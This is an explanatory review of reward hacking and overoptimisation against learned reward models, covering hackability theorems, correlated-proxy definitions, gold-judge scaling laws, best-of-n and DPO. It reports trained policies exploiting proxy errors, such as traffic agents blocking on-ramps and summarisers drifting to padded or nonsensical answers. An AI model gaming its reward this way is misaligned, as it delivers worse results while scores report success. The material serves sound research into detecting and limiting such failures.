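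The proof is more complicated for agents that act over many steps, because value isn't linear in the action probabilities. For example, tossing a coin once in a hallway and then walking steadily left or right is very different from tossing a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Value is linear in these counts. The proof takes any two policies with equal value under R₁ and finds a scaled-down copy of the difference between them inside the open set. There the two rewards must have the same lines (or planes) of equal value, so the two policies also have equal value under R₂.

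*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. It compares the direction in which a small change to the policy raises J₁ fastest with the direction that raises J₂ fastest. If the directions differ at any policy in the open set, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions are the same at every policy in the set, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

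### What an equivalent reward model would need

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) sets out when two reward functions order all policies alike. They may differ by a positive multiplier and by certain adjustments that cancel out over time or on average. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, this means that the reward model's score must equal

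$$a \times \text{true reward} + c(\text{prompt})$$

with a single positive multiplier a for all prompts. The constant c can differ from prompt to prompt, which is fortunate, since Bradley–Terry training leaves it undetermined.

A reward model can be hacked if it multiplies differences in true reward by different amounts for different kinds of questions, even if it ranks the answers to each question correctly. Suppose it doubles the differences between answers to cooking questions but scores answers to legal questions accurately. If a change to the policy raises the true reward of a cooking answer by 0.10 and lowers that of a legal answer by 0.15, the total true reward falls by 0.05. But the reward model counts the cooking improvement as 0.20, so the total score rises by 0.05.

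A reward model trained on noisy choices is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, so in practice learned reward models are hackable in the formal sense. Considering only good policies doesn't rule out hacking. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies within any fixed margin of the optimum contain an open set, as do the policies that nearly always take the same action. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives C 98% of the time and B 2% of the time has a proxy value of 0.990 and a true value of 0.992. Changing it to give C 99.1% of the time and A 0.9% of the time raises the proxy value to 0.991 and lowers the true value to 0.991. Limiting KL divergence doesn't rule out reversals either, because the policies within 1 nat of a starting policy also contain an open set, provided the starting policy gives every answer some probability.

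A real network doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition. There are far more possible answers of a few hundred tokens than there are weights in any network, so the policies a network can represent form a set with fewer dimensions than the space of all policies, and such a set contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give two small examples of infinite policy sets without open sets, only one of which allows a simplification. This gap in the theorem probably does little to prevent hacking in practice, though. If training can shift probability freely among just three answers while leaving the others alone, and the reward model gets the spacing of those three answers' rewards wrong, the triangle argument applies to them.

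### Comparing a few fixed systems

Evaluation often involves only a handful of finished systems, and the theory is more favorable for finite sets of policies. Under Theorem 2, any true reward and any finite set of policies have a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The published statement requires only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy can match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the policies equally, and ranking them equally makes the proxy trivial. The condition is easy to meet with three or more systems, and the correction leaves the rest of the theory unchanged.

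The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Some preference must reverse during this change, and it must pass through a tie first. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores some unequal policies as equal but reverses no preference. Suppose the only policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", with true values 0, 0.6 and 1. Lowering B's reward to 0 gives the proxy (0, 0, 1), which scores a decent answer the same as a useless one but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. On these three policies, the earlier proxy (0, 0.5, 1) is equivalent to the true reward, but it becomes hackable once the 55/45 gamble joins the set.

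Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a finite set of policies allows a simplification. Simplifications are harder to find because they must also keep every tie in the true reward. Each tie restricts how the reward can change, and if the tied policies behave in enough different ways, any change either breaks a tie or makes all the policies equal. If the true reward has no ties, a simplification always exists, again provided the visit counts don't all lie on one line. Even then, a designer can't choose freely which distinction to drop. In a two-state environment with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that for one ranking, a reward function could tie the two worst policies and keep the rest in order, but none could tie the middle two without making all four equal.

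Reward hacking is therefore less of a risk when comparing fixed systems. Five systems form only ten pairs, and if nobody built them to score well on this reward model, no optimization has pushed them towards its errors. But Theorem 2 shows only that a safe proxy exists. Its proof constructs one from the true reward, which nobody has, and gives no reason to think that a particular reward model is safe for a particular set of systems.

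To turn the three-answer example into such a comparison, suppose that a steady system gives the decent answer on every prompt, while an erratic one gives the excellent answer 55% of the time and the useless one 45% of the time. The reward model, despite its perfect pairwise accuracy, gives the erratic system the higher average. A human evaluation that counts wins prompt by prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because people would also prefer the erratic system's answer 55% of the time. They would have to judge how much better or worse each answer is to notice it.

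### A possibility, not a prediction

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". One difficulty is that it is symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against a proxy as much as the reverse. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing reward would undervalue that. Simple behaviour that the proxy undervalues is more of a worry, because it may appear early in training, when it can make the proxy look trustworthy, and then disappear as optimisation continues and the true reward falls.

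The definition also doesn't account for how training moves from one policy to another. It requires only that a reversal exist somewhere in the set, so Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend validating any resulting policy before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training would make it.

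In fact, the usual methods would not fall for the gamble in the three-answer example. When the proxy ranks every answer correctly, best-of-n picks the best answer in the sample. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if it reached its exact optimum, would multiply each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

As β shrinks and optimisation gets stronger, the policy's average true reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between true reward and score under the current policy. If true reward and score always rank answers the same way, that covariance can't be negative. Both methods would move the policy towards C, the best outcome. So on a single prompt, these idealised methods can lose true reward only if the reward model ranks some answers wrongly.

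Training on many prompts can also make some answers worse, because a network can't adjust its answer to each prompt independently. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, but it suggests that lowering the loss on some prompts raised it on others.

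To trade off improvements on different prompts well, an algorithm needs information about how much each one is worth. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm relying only on which answer people prefer can always find the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100, while the other makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although its improvements total only 0.4.

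Whether training against a flawed reward does harm also depends on how common wrongly rewarded answers are at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. When the initial share of these answers was 0.1, both the checker's reward and the true rate of correct answers rose. At 0.3, the rate of correct answers rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout.

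With stronger assumptions, we can predict reward hacking rather than only show that it is possible. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from five axioms, including that an agent has limited resources and that its evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. They derive that any optimised agent puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation misses. This seems to fit an agent that divides its effort between several tasks. It applies less clearly to the three-answer example, where the evaluation measures everything but slightly misjudges one answer.

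### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a useful definition should do two things that the strict one doesn't. It should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that were never proxies. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward makes things worse, but nobody would call that hacking. It should also set a threshold for true reward, below which a result counts as hacking rather than as merely mediocre.

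They define both relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or the language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward R if, for the situations and actions that the base policy produces,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

where the μ's are the averages and the σ's the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does so.

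Under this definition, the three-answer proxy is not hackable. If the base policy gives A, B and C equally often, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.99. Maximising the proxy leads to "always C", which raises the true value from 0.53 to 1. Skalse and colleagues' definition classes the same pair of reward functions as hackable because of a gamble that no sensible optimiser would choose.

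We can now add a fourth answer, D, which is worthless but has a proxy score of 2. If the base policy gives D once in a thousand times and the other answers equally often the rest of the time, the correlation drops only to 0.98. But the policy that maximises the proxy now always gives D, and the true value falls from 0.53 to 0. Correlation under the base policy is barely affected by answers that the base policy rarely gives, so it can show that a proxy is reasonable without showing that it is safe to maximise.

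Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on five tasks. In the language-model task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in every task, but optimising it without restraint pushed the true reward below the base policy's. The table gives medians over five runs (higher is better, and the units differ between rows).

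| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot answers | comes from a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
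| Watering tomatoes | rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic task, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so in ordinary driving a higher average speed had gone with shorter journeys. The tasks include well-known cases of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits those cases, but not how often a correlated proxy fails.

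When the definition is applied to reward models, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores affects the correlation r calculated across prompts. Measuring r on raw scores could therefore give a low figure for an excellent reward model, or a high one for a model that mainly recognises easy prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards first avoids this problem.

The definition has already helped researchers design training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to derive a penalty that limits how much worse a policy can become than its starting point, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also builds on the definition. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill also use a reference policy in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They collect human preferences between its behaviour and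 that of the policy trained on the proxy, and use these preferences to correct the proxy.

### How bad is a reversal?

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking compares the final policy with a base policy, which can be too lenient. Suppose true reward starts at 0.5, climbs to 0.9 and falls back to 0.6 while the proxy keeps rising. The definition doesn't count the fall from 0.9 as hacking because the final policy still beats the base policy, even though the developer could have had a better policy by stopping at 0.9.

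The comparison can also be too harsh, since an answer worse than the base policy's may still be better than no answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold for harm at the *baseline value*, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. It measures the severity of harm on a scale from the baseline down to an *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built comes close to the orthogonal value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same authors, notes that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, but proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe.

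Other researchers study how much optimisation can increase the true reward, rather than whether a reward function can be hacked. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller.

Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the strict definition by ignoring reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for simulators used in planning, but counts a reversal only if the change in value exceeds ε both in the simulator and in the real environment. In the three-answer example, no change of policy raises the proxy by more than 0.05 while lowering the true reward by more than 0.05, so the pair is unhackable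 under this second version with a tolerance of 0.05.

A simple calculation shows what determines the size of a reversal in general. Put the proxy and the true reward on the same scale, and let e(y) be the proxy reward of answer y minus its true reward. If a move from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, then

$$\text{proxy gain} + \text{true loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \max_y e(y) - \min_y e(y)$$

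For answers A, B and C the errors are 0, −0.1 and 0, so the gain in proxy reward and the loss in true reward can't add up to more than 0.1. Including D, which has an error of 2, raises this limit to 2.1. A policy that moves from "always B" to "always D" reaches the limit, gaining 1.5 in proxy reward and losing 0.6 in true reward. The limit depends on every answer the policy could give, including ones too rare to appear in any benchmark, so small errors on typical answers don't limit the damage.

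## How does true quality change as a reward model is optimised harder?

As a policy is optimised harder against a reward model, through training or selection, its true quality usually rises at first, peaks and then falls, while its scores keep rising. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies against one of their earlier reward models, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The team's final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 nats from their starting point. A policy at 250 nats wrote long, poor, eccentric summaries, although they still conveyed the rough gist of each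 post.

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgements. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $242 for crowdworkers to judge one model's answers to 805 instructions. At that price, a curve with fifty points costs about $12,000, and finding out how the curve changes with the size of the reward model requires measuring many such curves.

### The gold-judge experiment

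Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter gold judge from the InstructGPT project. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of its labels. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold judge much larger than the proxy to reflect the real setting, where human preferences are more complex than a network of finite size can capture.

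The policy answered general written instructions and had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL behaves like a squared distance (for small changes, doubling every shift in probability roughly quadruples it), so its square root is the more natural ruler. The gold reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

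$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, not by deriving them from theory. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and usually between reward models.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which gold reward initially rises with d, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as optimisation continues. If β were zero, gold reward would keep rising linearly with d. The proxy score rises roughly linearly, but at a rate greater than α, so even at the start gold reward rises less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute this early gap mostly to noise in the proxy, and β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

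### How far best-of-n moves a policy

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from n alone. To see how, rank all the answers the starting policy might give by their proxy score, and let u be the fraction of its output that scores lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

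$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, by then standard, is only an upper bound on how far best-of-n moves a policy. The derivation assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. If a policy can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

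The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000, so the formula is safe for answers of a paragraph or more. But it can badly overstate the movement on prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

### A worked example

In an invented example of the best-of-n curve, α = 1, β = 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

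| n | KL (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Gold reward always peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, which here means d = 2 and a gold reward of 1.00. Sixteen samples already give 90% of the attainable gain. Going from 148 samples, where the peak falls, to 1,000 raises the proxy score by about 0.5 and lowers gold reward by only 0.05. But by 1,000 samples the proxy score badly overstates the improvement, with a gain three times as large as the real one, and at n = 60,000 its gain is almost six times as large. Gold reward would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, but getting there would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

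The curve is an average over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt are much less orderly. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, it selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected a sentence about potholes, which had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

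Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it in an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the predicted curve. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### Reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning formula, log d replaces d inside the bracket, so gold reward falls more gradually after its peak. It peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats and returns to zero after 55 nats. The formula can't be right for very small d, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

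Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, as Lambert notes. Best-of-n selects from the starting policy's own answers, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy at every step, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change doesn't affect quality. For example, a policy that used British and American spelling equally often would move 0.69 nats if it switched entirely to American spelling, even if its answers were no better or worse. A limit of 10 nats is therefore loose for best-of-n and tight for PPO, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the two.

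The proxy score is a better measure of optimisation than distance from the initial policy when comparing best-of-n with PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first and then reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at the same average reward-model score, human raters judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

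None of these PPO runs used a KL penalty. In separate runs that did, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true quality. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell as size increased, so the peak was higher and came after more optimisation.

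A modest fall in β makes a large practical difference. If β in the worked example dropped from 0.25 to 0.125, the peak would double to 2.00, but reaching it would take 24 million samples. With a good enough reward model, the cost of sampling would stop a developer using best-of-n long before overoptimisation set in, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

More training data also helped, though α and β varied less regularly with data than with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. They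 found only weak evidence for this, which fits with static accuracy's poor record of predicting overoptimisation.

When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. This was surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought theirs could not do.

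Their formula also predicts how much fresh labels help. Suppose a developer divides a reinforcement learning run into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. This gain can't keep growing with k, because the formula fails for very short rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a simulation with a gold judge in which overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

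### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. The square-root law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026 fills this gap. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They derive it from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about the rewards, so it earns the average. The optimised policy can use the results of the M comparisons. Its gain over the starting policy is then at most

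$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality that limits how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Because the starting policy's reward behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution, the inequality gives, for every positive number t,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

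The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In other words, excellent answers are rare, and a policy that stays close to its starting point can't put much probability on them.

The part of the proof about data relies on counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. At best, the policy picks the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. This limit applies to any method of training the reward model.

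Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. They use all M comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, then choose the highest-ranked from a random sample of about $e^K$ relevant ones. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum.

If 1% of answers are relevant to any one prompt, 300,000 comparisons give a data limit of 4.2σ, and the data become the constraint once the policy's budget reaches about 8.7 nats. With 3 million comparisons the limit is 4.7σ, so ten times as much data raises it by 12%.

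Under this law, the attainable gain levels off once K passes log M, but it doesn't fall. In the construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers true reward on average. A shortage of data therefore can't by itself explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model must also give high scores to answers about which there is little evidence.

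To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 gold-labelled comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95% or 96% after they randomly reversed a third of the labels. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning made hardly any difference.

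With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is expected, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the log M and √(log M) curves, scaled to the same endpoints, never differ by more than about 4% of their total rise. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger proxies, where it fit significantly better with clean labels.

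Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy or use human preferences. Still, the practical conclusion that large increases in data allow small increases in safe optimisation doesn't depend on the exact formula.

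### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, since it has no separate reward model to exploit. It relies on the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which can be read backwards. Any policy π is the optimal policy for some reward, namely

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt, where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. Putting this *implicit reward* into the Bradley–Terry loss lets a developer train the policy directly on human comparisons.

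Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven penalty weights for each method. They measured the win rate as the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones. With all three methods, the win rate showed the familiar rise and fall as KL increased. With weak penalties, the policies were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

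Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show which equation describes it best.

DPO never uses a reward model to score new answers, so the cause can't be quite the same as before. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which leaves too much undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, X, Y and Z, where two labellers have compared Y with Z and disagreed, and nobody has looked at X. The loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of Y and Z, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its answers evenly between Y and Z minimises the loss, but so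 does one that almost always answers X and gives Y and Z the same tiny probability, even if X is nonsense.

In real tasks, almost all possible answers are absent from the preference data. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference in a toy problem, all three methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

For DPO and SLiC, the pairwise accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relationship with the policy's win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates.

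### Is a gold judge good enough?

Gao, Aouad, Rafailov and their colleagues all used a model to stand in for true quality. Gao and colleagues accept that such a gold judge can be wrong about what people want. In the riddle example, the gold judge gave the sentence about potholes a higher score than the sponge. Gao and colleagues' gold judge and proxies also had the same architecture and similar pretraining, so they may share errors, and a shared error never lowers the gold reward. For both reasons, the curves probably understate the damage.

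Human judgements support the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls. The evidence includes the summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues and a study by Dubois and colleagues that directly compared human and simulated judges. Dubois and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model, collected human preferences between its answers to 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on them. They then optimised against it with PPO, with best-of-n up to n = 1,024, and by fine-tuning on best-of-n answers. As the reward-model score rose, the share of answers that people preferred to a reference model's answers first rose and then declined.

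They repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human judges, both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. This time measured quality did not decline, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, contrary to what the human judges had found. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict of human raters roughly 65% of the time, about as often as another human did.

GPT-4 judged more consistently than humans did. A human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that noisy labels produce a worse reward model, which fails sooner under optimisation. When they used a pool of 13 differently prompted judges and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, the decline in true quality returned.

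So a gold judge that closely matches human opinion can still fail to show overoptimisation. This doesn't conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose curves fell even with a perfectly consistent gold judge. Their reward models were smaller than the 7-billion-parameter one in AlpacaFarm, and they went up to n = 60,000. With a cleaner and larger reward model, the peak may have been beyond the range Dubois and colleagues tested. Either way, a peak located with a consistent gold judge is likely to come later than the peak for a reward model trained on real human labels.

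Human raters are not a perfect measure of true reward either. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm tended to prefer longer answers, and optimisation lengthened the answers, from an average of 278 characters to 570 with best-of-16. Some of the measured improvement before the peak may therefore reflect length more than quality.

Developers who can't afford a gold judge or repeated human evaluation can use a cheaper check that Lambert describes. They split their human comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and optimise the policy against only one of them. If that model's score keeps rising while the other's stalls, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the first model. But both models learn from the same labellers, so if those labellers favour long answers, both scores will rise together.

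## Which errors of a reward model does optimisation find, and why?

Every reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Optimisation finds the answers scored too high, because best-of-n selects them and reinforcement learning makes them more common. Answers scored too low are passed over or become rarer, so those errors do little harm beyond losing some good answers. Errors that cancel out across all answers therefore no longer cancel out among the ones that optimisation selects. The damage depends on the kind of error, and random noise does the least.

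### Random noise

Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its true reward X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with X, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that, on average,

$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where each gain is the distance above the average answer. If X and Z both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. An answer can reach that score with a true reward of 3 and no luck, or with a true reward of 1.5 and a lucky error of 1.5. The second combination is more than nine times as likely, because under a normal distribution one large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones.

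A reward model this noisy would still rank 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. With best-of-16, the selected answers would score about 2.5 points above average but be only 1.25 points better. With best-of-1,000, they would score about 4.6 points above average and be 2.3 points better. The real improvement is half the improvement in score, but choosing from more answers always increases true reward.

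If all errors were like this, a developer could estimate the fraction once, discount every score by it and optimise as hard as the budget allowed. Gao and colleagues call the effect *regressional Goodhart* and note that it can't explain their results, because their gold reward eventually fell. Either the noise wasn't normal and independent, or something other than noise caused the fall.

### Answers unlike the training data

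Rare answers that a reward model badly overrates barely affect its training loss or its benchmark accuracy. Suppose a policy's ordinary answers all deserve 5 points and get 5, but one answer in 10,000 deserves 0 and gets 15. The reward model's average error on this policy's answers is 0.0015 points, which no ordinary test would detect.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 reaches its exact optimum. The worthless answer has a 10-point lead, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000. It now makes up 69% of the output, and the average true reward has fallen from 5 to about 1.6. The policy has moved only 5.7 nats from its starting point, far less than the 14 to 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisers.

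A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the answers researchers use to measure a reward model and the answers an optimised policy writes. It cites Fluri and colleagues (2025), among others, for earlier versions of the point.

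The example places its error where it does the most harm, but we should expect large errors on unusual answers anyway, because many different reward functions fit the same human choices. If the more complete answer in each training pair was usually also the longer one, a function that rewards completeness and a function that rewards length will both predict the choices well. They disagree about long answers full of padding, which an ordinary policy seldom writes but an optimised one may write constantly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covers, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

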